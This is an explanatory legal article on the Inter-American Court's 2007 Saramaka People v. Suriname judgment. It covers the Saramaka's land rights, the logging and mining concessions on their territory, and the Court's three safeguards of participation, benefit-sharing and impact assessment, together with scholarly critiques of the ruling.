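# Saramaka People v. Suriname: participation, benefit-sharing and impact assessment as conditions for taking resources from tribal land

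## Who are the Saramaka, and what did the Court decide?

*Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007) is an international human rights case about who controls the land and forest of the Saramaka, a people of about 30,000 in the interior of Suriname. Suriname is a former Dutch colony in north-eastern South America, independent since 1975. On 28 November 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the Saramaka own the territory they have traditionally used and occupied, although Surinamese law gave them no title to it. The Court also held that the state may still grant concessions there (permits to explore for or extract a resource such as timber or gold) if it meets certain conditions. The Court rules on breaches of the American Convention on Human Rights, which Suriname ratified in 1987.

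### The people and their land

The Saramaka (also spelled Saamaka) are one of six Maroon peoples in Suriname. Their ancestors were Africans whom Europeans enslaved and took to the colony from the seventeenth century on. They escaped into the rainforest, founded communities and fought the colonists for nearly a century. The anthropologist Richard Price recounts in *‘Development’ versus human rights* that in 1762, a century before general emancipation, the Dutch signed a peace treaty granting them freedom and territory. Price has worked with the Saramaka since 1966. He advised them and testified for them in the case, so he is not a neutral source, but Suriname did not dispute this history.

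The Saramaka could not use the treaty as their title deed, so their claim to the land had to rest on long use and occupation. In *Aloeboetoe*, an earlier case about Suriname, the Court had held in 1993 that nobody could invoke the treaty before a human rights tribunal, because it obliged the Saramaka to capture runaway slaves and return them to the governor for 10 to 50 florins each. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints first and may then refer them to the Court, agreed in *Report Nº 9/06* (2006).

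Estimates presented to the Court put the Saramaka population between 25,000 and about 34,000, with 63 communities on the Upper Suriname River and others to the north and west. In 2018, Price put the number at about 115,000. Part of the gap probably depends on who is counted, since many Saramaka live in French Guiana and the Netherlands. The Court also noted the lack of accurate census data.

Twelve matrilineal clans, called *lö*, hold the land, and every Saramaka belongs to his or her mother's clan. A clan allots land to its extended families and their members, who may use it but not sell it. The clan may not sell it either, because the whole territory belongs to the Saramaka as a people. Head captain Eddie Fonkie told the Court that if one clan tried to sell, the others would have the right to stop it. In 1992 testimony that the Commission quotes, Price described how the system worked day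 to day. Someone who wants a garden asks the village captain for a place in the clan's area, but cannot pass it on to his or her children, because the clan keeps it for posterity. People from other clans must ask permission even to pick food there. A paramount leader, the Gaa'man, ranks above the captains, but according to the Saramaka petitioners he has no direct authority over land.

Most Saramaka food comes from gardens that the women farm. The men fish and hunt wild pig, deer, tapir, monkeys and birds. The forest also supplies medicines, timber for houses and canoes, and palms for roofing and cooking oil. "The forest is like our market place," head captain Wazen Eduards told the judges. The Saramaka have long cut wood to sell as well as to use. Price showed the Court a map on which Saramaka had made hundreds of marks showing which trees they use and where they grow. Sacred sites lie throughout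 the territory, and the Saramaka associate the land with the memory of the escape from slavery, which they call "first time".

The Saramaka had already lost part of their land in the 1960s, under Dutch rule, when the Afobaka hydroelectric dam flooded it and forced whole communities to move to what Surinamers call "transmigration" villages. The dam was built to power a bauxite refinery on the coast. The Commission mentioned the dam in one sentence of its application and, when a judge asked about it, called it a historical fact. Victims' lawyers may add legal arguments to a case before the Court but not new facts, so the judges declined to consider three and a half pages on the dam's continuing effects, and the ruling offers no remedy for the flooded land.

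### The concessions and what they did

Surinamese law treated the Saramaka as occupants of state land. All land without a title belongs to the state, and Article 41 of the constitution makes natural resources the property of the nation. A 1982 decree requires officials allocating state land to respect the "rights" of Maroons and indigenous people to their villages, settlements and farm plots, but only where this does not conflict with the general interest, which includes any project in an approved development plan. The Forest Management Act of 1992 protects customary rights to the same places "as much as possible". Neither law covers hunting grounds or open forest. Under the Mining Decree of 1986, only people with a registered title or a right derived from one can claim compensation when the state grants a mining right over land. The Saramaka had no such title and could not get one as a people,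 because the state issued titles to individuals and legal entities, and the law did not recognise the Saramaka as a legal entity.

The Court found that from 1997 to 2004 Suriname had granted at least four logging concessions on Saramaka territory, as well as mining concessions. The Commission names two logging companies, Ji Shen and Tacoba Forestry Consultants, and one private holder, D.W. Leysner. According to the petitioners, the Saramaka first heard of Tacoba's concession when its workers arrived and started cutting. A 1999 ministry map showed two more concessions for gravel and three for gold. Nobody had begun mining under these, but illegal gold miners were working in the area and contaminating food sources with mercury.

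Some concession holders were Saramaka, as Suriname stressed. Captain Cesar Adjako told the Court that he had applied for a concession because, under a new law, people could sell the wood they cut only if they had a concession in their own name. He wanted his children to be able to go on cutting. The petitioners added that some Saramaka had applied for concessions to keep outsiders from getting the same forest.

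Rudy Strijk, the former district commissioner, testified for the state that officials consulted the Saramaka only if an area held sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. He had thought consultation unnecessary for the logging concessions because no such sites had been reported. But a map by Peter Poole, a geographic mapping specialist who had helped the Saramaka chart their territory, showed that they hunted, fished and gathered extensively inside the concessions.

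Poole and Robert Goodland visited the concessions and their surroundings between 2002 and 2007. Goodland was a former chief environmental adviser to the World Bank Group and had drafted its first policy on tribal peoples. Both traced much of the damage to the loggers' badly built bridges, which blocked numerous creeks. These creeks were the main source of drinking water and also supplied water for cooking, washing, gardens and fishing. Water spread over the forest floor behind the blockages, and the land could no longer grow the usual crops. Families abandoned some farms. Goodland called the operations "among the worst planned, most damaging and wasteful logging possible". Silvi Adjako, whose farms lay in the path of one company, described the same blocked creeks and standing water. Hugo Jabini, a founder of the Association of Saramaka Authorities, said that the flooded forest was turning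 to swamp, that game stayed away, and that the spirits were "greatly offended".

All these witnesses came from the Saramaka side or from the Commission, and the judges did not say how much land had been ruined. But Suriname offered little to rebut them. It objected that Poole's earlier research lacked official approval, and it denied that the concessions had affected traditional interests. The Commission noted that the state had produced no evidence that the land was unharmed. The government's own forestry statistics showed that the loggers had removed a considerable quantity of valuable timber, for which the Saramaka received nothing.

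### From petition to judgment

The Association of Saramaka Authorities and twelve clan captains petitioned the Commission on 27 October 2000, after complaints to Suriname's president went unanswered. In August 2002 the Commission asked Suriname to suspend all logging and mining concessions on Saramaka land while it investigated. Suriname replied that it had granted no new concessions since then, but the petitioners said it was ignoring the request.

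Settlement talks began in 2003 and went badly. According to the minutes Suriname sent the Commission that October, the government was unlikely to issue collective land titles to the Saramaka or any other group, which was the petitioners' main demand. The petitioners withdrew from the talks in August 2004. The Commission held two hearings that year, found on 2 March 2006 that Suriname had violated the Convention, and took the case to the Court on 23 June.

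Suriname raised several preliminary objections. It argued that the captains had not obtained the Gaa'man's permission to file the petition. The Court replied that the Convention lets any group of persons petition, with or without a paramount leader's approval. Suriname also argued that the Saramaka should first have sued in domestic courts, but the Court rejected this objection because Suriname had raised it too late. The judges heard witnesses on 9 and 10 May 2007 and gave judgment that November.

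### How the Court found a property right

The Convention does not mention communal land. Article 21 gives everyone the right to use and enjoy "his property", lets the law subordinate that use to the interest of society, and requires just compensation when the state deprives someone of property. In 2001, in a case brought by the Awas Tingni community of Nicaragua, the Court had interpreted this article to cover land that an indigenous community holds in common, and it had done so again in two cases from Paraguay. Each time it reasoned that such communities depend on their land for their culture and spiritual life as well as their livelihood, so a property right that ignored communal ownership would not protect their survival.

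Suriname was a harder case because it had no laws on indigenous rights comparable to those of Nicaragua and Paraguay, and it had not ratified Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a treaty on indigenous and tribal peoples. In its earlier rulings, the Court had drawn on such laws and on Convention 169. It had relied on Article 29(b) of the American Convention, which forbids reading any right more narrowly than the state's own laws or its other treaties do.

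Suriname had, however, ratified the two United Nations human rights covenants in 1977. Article 1 of both provides that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources and that no one may deprive them of their means of subsistence. Article 27 of the covenant on civil and political rights protects the culture of minorities, which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets to include ways of life tied to a territory. Because Article 21 of the American Convention on Human Rights could not protect less than the covenants do, the Court concluded that it gives the Saramaka the right to enjoy property according to their communal tradition.

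The Court's argument is weakest where it relies on Article 1. Suriname had told the Commission that self-determination belongs to nations, not to communities inside a state. The Court cited a UN committee's expression of concern in its 2003 review of Russia to show that the article applies to indigenous peoples, but this is little support for a property right. The argument also relies heavily on Article 27 and the Court's own earlier rulings.

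The Saramaka are not indigenous to Suriname. The Court classed them as a tribal people, meaning a group that comes from elsewhere but has a distinct culture and economy, lives at least partly by its own norms, and has a special tie to its territory. It had already applied its case law on indigenous land to another Maroon community in *Moiwana* (2005) and saw no reason to depart from that approach. The right protects a people's relationship to its land, and on that reasoning it does not matter who arrived first. Suriname objected that some Saramaka had joined "modern society" and lived in the capital, Paramaribo. The Court answered that this did not make the Saramaka any less distinct as a people, and that Saramaka custom should determine which members may assert communal rights.

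Suriname also argued that it was unclear who owned what among the Saramaka, that a special law for them would discriminate against everyone else, and that its courts might recognise communal property if the Saramaka sued. The Court answered that the state could resolve the uncertainty about ownership by consulting the Saramaka, and that treating people in unequal situations unequally is not necessarily discrimination. It also found that the chance of a judge one day recognising a right is no substitute for recognising it, which no Surinamese court had yet done. Suriname offered the Saramaka only a privilege to use land, which the state could take away.

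### Violations and orders

The Court found violations of three rights in the Convention. Suriname had breached Article 21 by giving communal property no effect in its law and by the way it granted concessions. It had breached Article 3, the right to recognition as a person before the law, because it recognised each Saramaka individually but not the people as a body able to own land or go to court. The judges observed that the dispute over whether the captains or the Gaa'man spoke for the Saramaka resulted from this lack of recognition. Suriname had also breached Article 25, the right to judicial protection, because the remedies it cited were open only to individuals or to holders of state-issued titles. In one earlier case, a Surinamese court had refused a community's request to revoke a mining concession on the ground that the community lacked legal capacity, and had referred the community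 to the minister who had issued the concession.

The Court did not forbid concessions on Saramaka land. It made them subject to three safeguards:

- **Effective participation:** the state must involve the Saramaka, in line with their customs and traditions, in any plan for development, investment, exploration or extraction within their territory.
- **Benefit-sharing:** the state must guarantee that they receive a reasonable benefit from any such plan.
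- **Impact assessment:** the state must issue no concession until independent and technically capable bodies, under its supervision, have assessed the environmental and social effects.

Suriname had met none of them, either for the logging concessions or for the small-scale gold concessions. The Court ordered it to:

- mark out the Saramaka territory and grant collective title to it, starting within three months and finishing within three years, and meanwhile to refrain from acts that would affect the land unless the Saramaka consent;
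- review the existing concessions, to see whether the people's survival requires changes to the holders' rights;
- recognise the Saramaka's collective legal personality;
- remove the legal obstacles to their property rights and pass laws, in consultation with them, that secure their title and their control of the territory;
- adopt laws or other measures that guarantee consultation and a share of benefits and, "when necessary", the right to give or withhold consent;
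- ensure that independent impact assessments precede any new concession;
- provide effective legal remedies for violations of communal property;
- pay US$675,000 into a development fund for schooling, housing, farming, health care, electricity and drinking water.

Suriname also had to publish the main parts of the judgment in Dutch and pay for two radio broadcasts of key passages in the Saramaka language. The three-year deadline for granting title passed around the end of 2010. In 2018, Price wrote that the state was still postponing compliance.

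The Saramaka's lawyers had also asked for an official apology, which the Court did not order, and for a legal guarantee of their clients' right to refuse any activity that might affect their land. The Court granted that right only "when necessary".

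## Why may the state grant concessions on land the Saramaka own?

Owning the land did not settle who owned the resources on and under it. Head captain Wazen Eduards told the judges that his people owned everything from the treetops down to "the very deepest place that you could go under the ground". Suriname argued that, under Article 41 of its constitution and Article 2 of the Mining Decree, the state owns all natural resources, has an inalienable right to exploit them and may grant concessions for them to third parties. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted neither claim. It gave the Saramaka a right to some of the resources but allowed the state, under certain conditions, to let others extract any of them.

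Suriname also argued that if the Court did recognise a right to resources, it should cover only those the Saramaka traditionally used for subsistence, such as farming, hunting and fishing, and for their religious and cultural needs, and not any other interest in forests or minerals. The Court's definition was fairly close to this.

### Which resources the right covers

The Court had already held in *Yakye Axa* (2005) and *Sawhoyamaxa* (2006), two cases from Paraguay, that Article 21 protects the resources tied to a community's culture. In paragraph 121 of the Saramaka judgment, it explained that a people owns the resources it has traditionally used for the same reasons that it owns the land it has traditionally occupied, because without them it could not survive physically or culturally. A right to the land alone would be "meaningless" to people who live from what is on it. The Court concluded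 that Article 21 protects the resources a people has traditionally used and needs for the "survival, development and continuation" of its way of life.

The Saramaka's property right covers a natural resource only if they have used it and need it. Ariel Dulitzky, in *When Afro-Descendants Became Tribal Peoples* (2010), calls this a cultural approach, because the Court based collective property on the community's identity and its relationship with its territory. The right is therefore limited to what their culture depends on. It covers the treetops, but it covers resources deep underground only if they meet both conditions.

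South Africa's Constitutional Court had gone further in *Richtersveld* (2003), affirming an indigenous people's right to the minerals in its land on the basis of a national law about returning land taken under racist policies. The Inter-American Court mentioned that ruling in a footnote but did not discuss whether the Saramaka should have the same right. It also cited Canada's Supreme Court and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which had both held that a state may restrict such rights under certain conditions.

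The judges noted in paragraph 126 that this definition created a difficulty, because almost any extraction damages something the right protects. Mining is likely to spoil the water where the Saramaka fish, and logging disturbs the forest where they hunt and gather fruit. If Article 21 forbade all interference with protected resources, the state could hardly grant any concession on Saramaka land, even for a mineral the Saramaka had never used. The Court rejected this strict reading. Article 21 makes property subject to the interest of society, so the state may restrict the right "under certain circumstances".

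The text of the article supports this step. It allows the law to restrict property in the interest of society, but the state must show separately that each concession, such as a logging permit, serves that interest.

### Timber and gold

From paragraph 143 on, the Court applied its definition to the two kinds of concession in the case. Timber was the easier of the two. Based on Price's map of useful trees and captain Cesar Adjako's account of selling wood, the judges found that the Saramaka had traditionally "harvested, used, traded and sold" forest products and still did. Trade therefore counts as traditional use, which Suriname had not conceded. But the judges also said the Saramaka sold wood "for subsistence purposes", so it is unclear how large a timber business the right would protect.

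Although the timber belongs to the Saramaka, the Court held only that the state should not have granted the logging concessions "unless and until" it had complied with the three safeguards.

The judges found that gold fell outside the definition because, "possible individual exceptions" aside, the Saramaka had not traditionally used it in their culture or economy and had shown no particular relationship with it beyond the general claim to own everything. But gold mining on their territory will necessarily affect resources they do need, such as waterways, so the state owes them the same three safeguards. The Court extended this reasoning to every other resource that the Saramaka have not traditionally used but whose extraction will necessarily affect resources vital to their way of life. It restated both holdings in its interpretation judgment of 12 August 2008, which answered Suriname's questions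 about the case.

The safeguards thus apply to timber because the state is disposing of something the Saramaka own, and to gold because mining damages other things they own. The Court did not require proof of damage from gold mining. It noted that no large-scale mining had taken place on the territory, but held that Suriname had violated Article 21 simply by issuing small-scale gold concessions without the safeguards.

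The legal scholar Antkowiak (2013), in *Rights, Resources, and Rhetoric*, reads paragraph 155 as implying that the state might be free to extract a mineral the Saramaka had never used if it could do so without harming anything vital. He worries that governments will commission studies that declare a resource non-traditional and then skip consultation. He objects that only the people concerned can explain what a resource means to them, and only a thorough assessment can show what a mine will do. This gap in protection is probably narrower than he fears, because paragraph 129 requires participation in "any" extraction plan within the territory, and the Court had already accepted that all extraction there could affect some subsistence resource to a greater or lesser degree. Antkowiak himself notes that the 2008 interpretation judgment may be more demanding, since the Court there called for consultation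 on any proposed restriction of the Saramaka's property rights.

The distinction between traditional and other resources matters more for what the Saramaka may do themselves. When Suriname asked about this in 2008, the Commission replied that the Court had not meant to require the Saramaka to seek concessions for resources they have always used, such as timber. The Saramaka's lawyers suspected that Suriname wanted "the decisive authority" over every non-traditional activity on the territory, whoever carried it out. They pointed to the Saramaka's right, also recognized in the 2007 judgment, to manage and effectively control their territory under their own customary laws.

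### The test for restricting property

In paragraph 127 the Court set out four conditions for any restriction of property under Article 21. The restriction must be:

- established by law beforehand;
- necessary;
- proportionate;
- aimed at a legitimate objective in a democratic society.

The Court took this test from *Yakye Axa*, where it had adapted it from earlier rulings, including some on freedom of expression. As Jo Pasqualucci (2009) explains in *International Indigenous Land Rights*, the Court there considered a restriction necessary only if it satisfied an imperative public interest, not if it was merely useful. To be proportionate, it must be closely tailored to its aim and interfere with the right as little as possible. The collective aim must also clearly outweigh the need for full enjoyment of the right.

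The Court added a fifth condition, the survival limit, for the land of indigenous and tribal peoples (paragraph 128). A restriction must not deny a people's traditions and customs in a way that endangers its survival as a people.

This is a demanding list, and the Court applied very little of it. In paragraph 129, it introduced the three safeguards to ensure that concessions respect the survival limit. In assessing the actual concessions, it examined whether Suriname had met the safeguards and what damage the loggers had done, but not whether the country had an imperative need for the timber or whether the state could have raised the same money with less harm. In paragraph 143, where it summarised what a state must do to restrict communal property "legitimately", it mentioned only the safeguards.

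This has a reasonable explanation. A restriction that fails one condition is unlawful even if it meets the others, so the judges could stop once they had found that Suriname met none of the safeguards. They also never said that the safeguards are sufficient. In paragraph 158 they wrote that the state may grant concessions "only if" it meets them, and in 2008 the Court repeated the four-part test and the survival limit and added that the state "must satisfy each of the requirements". Formally, then, a government that has consulted the Saramaka, shared the benefits and assessed the impact must still show that the concession is necessary and proportionate.

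The judgment gives no example of a concession that fails for lack of necessity, although there was one in the evidence. Goodland and Poole had testified that the loggers' bridges blocked creeks unnecessarily, and an operation that does needless damage can hardly be the one that interferes least. If the judges had found that the logging concessions failed for this reason, later courts could have used the finding against a government that followed the procedure but then let a company log badly.

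Suriname understood the judgment to mean that it could grant concessions once it had met the three requirements. Its questions to the Court were mostly of this kind. In a brief of May 2008, which the Forest Peoples Programme (2010) later published, the Saramaka's lawyers complained that six of the state's seven questions concerned how it might restrict their clients' rights. (One of these lawyers, Fergus MacKay, worked for that organisation.)

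Forest Peoples Programme's *Indigenous Peoples' Rights and Conservation* describes two later African cases that tested whether restrictions on land rights were proportionate. In a case brought by the Endorois of Kenya, the African Commission found that the denial of their rights over ancestral land was disproportionate. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights reached a similar result for the Ogiek, another Kenyan people. The cases show that judges can apply the test to communal land, but both involved removing people from their land in the name of conservation, which is easier to find excessive than a concession that leaves the owners in place.

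### Denial of survival, or significant effect?

The Court described the permissible harm from a concession in two ways. In paragraph 128, a restriction is permissible as long as it "does not deny their survival as a tribal people". In its conclusions in paragraph 158, the Court said the state must also put in place "adequate safeguards and mechanisms" to ensure that extraction does "not significantly affect" the traditional lands and resources. It had used similar language in paragraph 154, when it faulted Suriname for failing to prevent "major damage" to the territory and its communities.

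Suppose a gold mine poisons one tributary. Several villages lose their fish and drinking water, but the Saramaka as a whole keep their clans, their gardens and most of their forest. Under paragraph 128 alone, a government could argue that the mine is lawful because the people has survived. That argument would fail under paragraph 158, because the mine has significantly affected the water. The Saramaka would also have an easier case to prove under paragraph 158, since they can document a ruined creek much more easily than a threat to their existence as a people.

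The more permissive wording has a doubtful source. The Court supported paragraph 128 with *Länsman v. Finland* (1994), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered quarrying in a reindeer-herding area. According to the Court's footnote, the Committee allows development as long as it does not "fully extinguish" an indigenous people's way of life. Antkowiak points out that the Committee never said this. In the passage that Pasqualucci quotes, it said that measures amounting to a denial of the right to culture are forbidden, while those with "a certain limited impact" are not necessarily forbidden. Under the footnote's wording, the state could go well beyond a limited impact, as long as it did not extinguish the way of life entirely. The Court repeated the footnote in 2008.

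Paragraph 158 cannot be an absolute ban on significant effects, however, because elsewhere in the judgment the Court required the people's consent for large projects with a major impact. That rule would be pointless if no such project could go ahead. The three passages can be read consistently if the state may not authorise significant effects on its own, but the Saramaka may consent to them, and the survival limit applies even then. The Court did not state this reading explicitly.

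Suriname preferred the standard in paragraph 128. In its request for interpretation, it told the Court that a concession's impact must not amount to a denial of the people's survival. According to the people's lawyers, Suriname took this to mean only that a project must not endanger the Saramaka's lives. The lawyers proposed a standard much closer to the one in paragraph 158. By the Court's account, they wanted the state to assess how far projects, separately or cumulatively, "interfere with, impair, or negate" the Saramaka's relationships to their lands and resources. The Court agreed with them that survival means much more than staying alive.

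### The state's case: sovereignty and development

Suriname's best argument was that the country's natural wealth belongs to all its citizens, so the government has to weigh one people's claims against the needs of the rest. In the 2008 proceedings, it told the Court that it was balancing the Saramaka's property against the economic development of the whole country, not against the rights of other individuals. It also raised the concern that excluding Saramaka who live close to a concession from the benefits could hinder development and divide the Saramaka among themselves.

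This position is not unusual for minerals. Convention 169 provides for states that keep ownership of underground resources, and requires them to consult the peoples concerned before allowing exploration or mining. Suriname's Mining Decree vests all minerals in the state, including those under privately titled land, and offers the titleholder compensation, so the state's claim to the gold did not single out the Saramaka. A people with a right to participation, benefits and an impact assessment is, at least on paper, better protected than a titleholder under the decree.

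The argument is much weaker for timber. It also has a basic flaw as a defence under the Convention, because a state cannot cite its own constitution to excuse a breach of a treaty it has ratified. Price reads the judgment as obliging Suriname to change its laws and, if necessary, its constitution. The Court did order the state to recognise collective title to a territory that includes the natural resources necessary for the people's "social, cultural[,] and economic survival". That order is hard to reconcile with Article 41 of the constitution.

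Pasqualucci responds to the point about development by arguing that logging and mining may well benefit society when some of the money goes to the state, but that this would be equally true if the state took the resources from private land. If revenue alone justified the taking, the state could take resources from any owner. In this case the revenue was also largely hypothetical, because the Court did not ask what the country had gained from the concessions.

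### Did the Court concede too much?

Pasqualucci questions the Court's use of the four-part test from its Paraguayan cases. In those cases, communities were trying to recover land that private owners already held, and the Court used the test to weigh one property claim against another. The Saramaka were still living on their land, and the competing interest existed only because the state had granted concessions to companies. She finds it "somewhat surprising" that the Court accepted investment and development as grounds for restricting the Saramaka's property rights. She is most troubled that a state that has already granted a concession must judge whether the communal right or the concession holder's profit should give way, and so "the outcome of these decisions seems evident".

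The Court provided some checks, such as independent impact assessments and remedies in Suriname's own courts, and it kept the case open to monitor compliance. The test can also work in the Saramaka's favour, since in paragraph 157 the judges told Suriname to consider whether the people's survival requires restricting the rights of existing concession holders. But international supervision is slow. Seven years passed between the Saramaka's petition and the judgment, and logging continued during that time.

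Antkowiak also objects to the definition of protected resources. In paragraph 95, the Court read Article 21 as giving tribal peoples a right to "freely determine and enjoy" their own development, but it then protected only the resources essential to their survival. A people that freely determines its development might decide to start mining gold. Antkowiak reports that Price later called the requirement of traditional use "disturbingly essentialist" because it ties a people's rights to an outsider's idea of its past. The Court's acceptance of the timber trade eases this problem a little, but it doesn't protect resources that are new to the Saramaka.

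Antkowiak objects more broadly that property is the wrong foundation. A state could consult the community, commission a study and pay reasonable benefits, then ignore what it had learned and inflict serious damage, "all the while complying with the Court's requirements". This objection holds if the safeguards are the only requirements, but not if courts take the necessity test and paragraph 158 seriously, which the judges in this case left to others.

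In the Court's defence, the Convention has no article on self-determination, and its article on property expressly permits restrictions. Antkowiak would rather base indigenous rights on Article 4, the right to life, which the Court has interpreted to include the conditions for a dignified existence. But neither the Commission nor the Saramaka's lawyers had alleged a violation of that article.

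## What do the three safeguards require?

Whether a state could comply with the Court and still do serious damage, as Antkowiak fears, depends on how much each safeguard requires. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights devoted five paragraphs to participation and consent, three to benefit-sharing, and little more than a sentence to the content of impact assessments. Suriname asked about this gap, so much of the detail comes from the interpretation judgment of August 2008, including the rules on who speaks for the Saramaka and who receives the money.

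The safeguards apply to any "development or investment plan". The Court defined this in a footnote as any proposed activity that may affect the integrity of the territory's land and resources, particularly a logging or mining concession, and set no minimum size. In 2008 the Court wrote of plans "in or affecting" the territory, so a mine just outside the boundary would presumably count if its waste ran into Saramaka creeks. Suriname had also raised tourism, but the Court said this fell outside the facts of the case.

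### Consultation before the decision

Under paragraph 133 of the 2007 judgment, the state must "actively consult" the Saramaka, so it has to approach them rather than wait for objections. It must consult them in the early stages of a plan, not only when it needs their approval. The Court explained that early notice gives communities time to discuss the plan among themselves and reply properly. These discussions take time because the Saramaka have more than 60 communities and twelve clans, each with its own land.

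The state must both give and accept information, in what the Court called "constant communication". It must make the Saramaka aware of possible risks, including those to health and the environment. In 2008 the Court added that the information must be in an understandable and publicly accessible format. It did not say how this applies to a people whose language is not the language of government, but a technical report in Dutch would hardly meet the requirement. The Court also cited the Inter-American Commission's view, from a case about Maya communities in Belize, that all members of a community must be fully and accurately informed. So telling a few leaders is probably not enough, even if those leaders will make the decision.

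The talks must be in good faith, follow culturally appropriate procedures, take account of the Saramaka's traditional ways of making decisions, and aim at an agreement, though they need not produce one. The Court wrote in 2008 that after a consultation, the Saramaka will tell the state what they have decided and on what basis. The state may then decide otherwise, except on the large projects that require their consent.

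This makes good faith very important, but the Court gave no test for distinguishing sincere talks that failed from talks that the state never meant to succeed. The Saramaka's lawyers offered a partial answer in Forest Peoples Programme's *Response of the Victims’ Representatives to the State of Suriname’s Request* (2008), where they suggested looking at how far the state had changed the project in response to what the people said. They cited a case from Finland in which the UN Human Rights Committee noted that the forestry service had partly altered its logging plans after consulting the complainants. A judge can at least check this by comparing the first plan with the last, although a state could pad its first plan with things it was ready to give up.

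The Court relied partly on Suriname's own statements as authority. Suriname had voted for the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in September 2007, two months before the judgment. Under Article 32, states are to consult indigenous peoples in order to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their land. Suriname's delegate said that states should seek prior consultation to prevent "a disregard for human rights", but that the level of consultation depended on the circumstances. Suriname also argued in the case that the level depends on what rights the tribe has. The Court agreed. Because it had found that the Saramaka own their territory, it held that they are always entitled to consultation and sometimes to more than consultation.

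In practice, officials had followed a very different principle. Strijk, the district commissioner, accepted that the authorities should consult traditional leaders before approving concessions that might affect communities in the "direct vicinities". But he testified that "consultation doesn't take place" where an area has no sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots.

This procedure is circular. The Saramaka know where their sacred sites are, and officials who do not ask them are unlikely to find out. The lack of reported sites in the logging areas may only have meant that nobody had asked.

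Strijk's list was also too short. Like Surinamese law, it left out the forest between the settlements, so an official could follow the statute and still license a village's hunting ground without telling the hunters. The Forest Peoples Programme brief quotes guidance on why such lists fail from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for lending to companies. According to the guidance, Indigenous peoples may use a place only occasionally for ceremonies, it may be far from where they live, and the use may not be tied to a specific site.

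The judges concluded that this procedure "evidently fails" to guarantee participation. Strijk had made consultation depend on whether certain sites were present. The Court held that the state must always consult within the territory, and the only question is whether it also needs consent.

### Who speaks for the Saramaka?

According to the Court's summary, Suriname asked after the judgment whom it had to consult: all the captains together, the captains of the area concerned, the Gaa'man (the paramount leader) or some other body. It also asked whether it had to consult "every individual, organ or entity" among the Saramaka, since the Court had allowed any group of persons to file a petition.

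The Court replied that its judgment had deliberately not specified whom the state must consult. The Saramaka decide who represents them "in each consultation process" and inform the state, which must then consult those people. The right to petition had no bearing on who those representatives should be. This makes sense because someone who files a petition only starts a complaint, while a representative in a consultation may agree to the use of other people's land.

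The representatives may change from one project to the next. The Forest Peoples Programme brief explains that, under Saramaka law, who must consent depends on the circumstances. For example, a small project inside one clan's forest might concern only that clan, while a road across the territory might concern everyone. A government that insisted on one permanent contact would be asking the Saramaka to give up part of their law.

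The Saramaka must choose their own representatives, partly because the state could otherwise look for the captain most likely to agree, obtain his signature and call this participation. In 2007 the Court linked the choice of representatives to legal personality. Once the law recognises the Saramaka as a people, representatives chosen under their traditions, rather than individual members, will be responsible for decisions about the territory. A Saramaka who holds a logging concession in his own name therefore does not speak for the people when he applies for another.

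In support, the lawyers cited *Yatama* (2005), in which the Court had ordered Nicaragua to let indigenous peoples take part in decisions through their own institutions. They also cited Article 18 of the UN declaration, on representatives chosen by the peoples themselves. They added that Suriname could ask the Saramaka for clarification if it was unsure about their customs, but that it was not "best placed" to interpret those customs.

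The rule works less well when the Saramaka disagree among themselves. If the Gaa'man and the captains each named a delegation, the Court would require the Saramaka to settle the dispute by their own customs. It did not say how long the state must wait, or what happens if a ministry talks only to the side friendlier to it. The Saramaka would then have to go to court, but in 2008 Surinamese law still did not recognise them as a body that could sue. This part of the participation safeguard therefore depends on a separate order in the same judgment, which requires Suriname to recognise their collective legal personality.

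### The impact assessment

The state had completed no assessment of the logging concessions' environmental or social effects. The Court based this finding on the testimony of Rene Somopawiro, the acting director of the government's Foundation for Forest Management and Production Control. The judges did not have to decide what a good assessment would have looked like, and they said little about it.

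The 2007 judgment was slightly unclear even about when the assessment had to be done. Under paragraph 129, the state may issue no concession "unless and until" the assessment is done, but paragraph 155, on gold, refers to an assessment before "the commencement of the project". A ministry could have read the second phrase as permission to grant the concession first and commission the study before digging began. In 2008 the Court confirmed that the assessment must be complete before the state grants the concession. The order matters because a company that already holds a concession has rights of its own, and officials are then more likely to ask how the company should work than whether it should be there.

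The assessors must be "independent and technically capable", and the state must supervise them. But paragraph 158 of the 2007 judgment refers to a state that "performs or supervises" assessments, which could suggest that a ministry may do the work itself. The 2008 judgment again requires independent entities, but the Court did not say whom they must be independent of, who selects them or who pays them. A company that wants the timber has an interest in a report that finds little harm, and so may a government that wants the revenue. If the company hires the assessors and the ministry approves their work, their independence could be only formal.

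The Court answers this, if at all, by linking supervision to participation. It wrote in 2008 that the state's duty to supervise assessments "coincides" with its duty to guarantee that the Saramaka take part in the granting of concessions. The state must also consult the Saramaka on the results. Their lawyers had asked for a right to participate in the assessment itself and to receive all relevant information about it, but the Court said only that assessments must respect the people's traditions and culture.

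Assessments must also conform to "relevant international standards and best practices". In a footnote, the Court gave the Akwé: Kon guidelines as an example, calling them among the most comprehensive and widely used standards for assessments that concern indigenous and tribal peoples. The guidelines cover cultural, environmental and social effects. They apply to developments that take place on, or are likely to affect, sacred sites or land and waters that indigenous and local communities have traditionally occupied or used.

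According to the Forest Peoples Programme brief, the member states of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the guidelines by consensus, with considerable input from indigenous peoples. Suriname has been bound by that convention since 1995. The guidelines are not binding, but the lawyers argued that they should determine what the American Convention requires of an assessment. The Court had done something similar in *Moiwana*, where it used UN principles on displaced people to interpret the right to freedom of movement. It did not go that far in the Saramaka case. A state that ignored the guidelines would not automatically violate the judgment, but it would have to show that it had followed a comparable standard.

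The Court held that an assessment should address the cumulative impact of existing and proposed projects. This largely followed the position of the lawyers, who had pointed out that several small projects can together do as much harm as a large one, or more. Otherwise a government could divide a forest into a dozen small concessions and assess each separately, and each study could find little harm. The UN Human Rights Committee had already taken a cumulative approach in a second case about the Länsman family, reindeer herders in Finland, where it considered past logging together with logging approved for later years. On the Court's wording, an assessor should presumably also count the Afobaka dam, which the judges had excluded from the case.

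The lawyers also wanted each study to include a human rights impact assessment, to show how a project would affect other rights connected with the land, such as freedom of religion at sacred sites. The Court recorded this request in 2008 but did not grant it.

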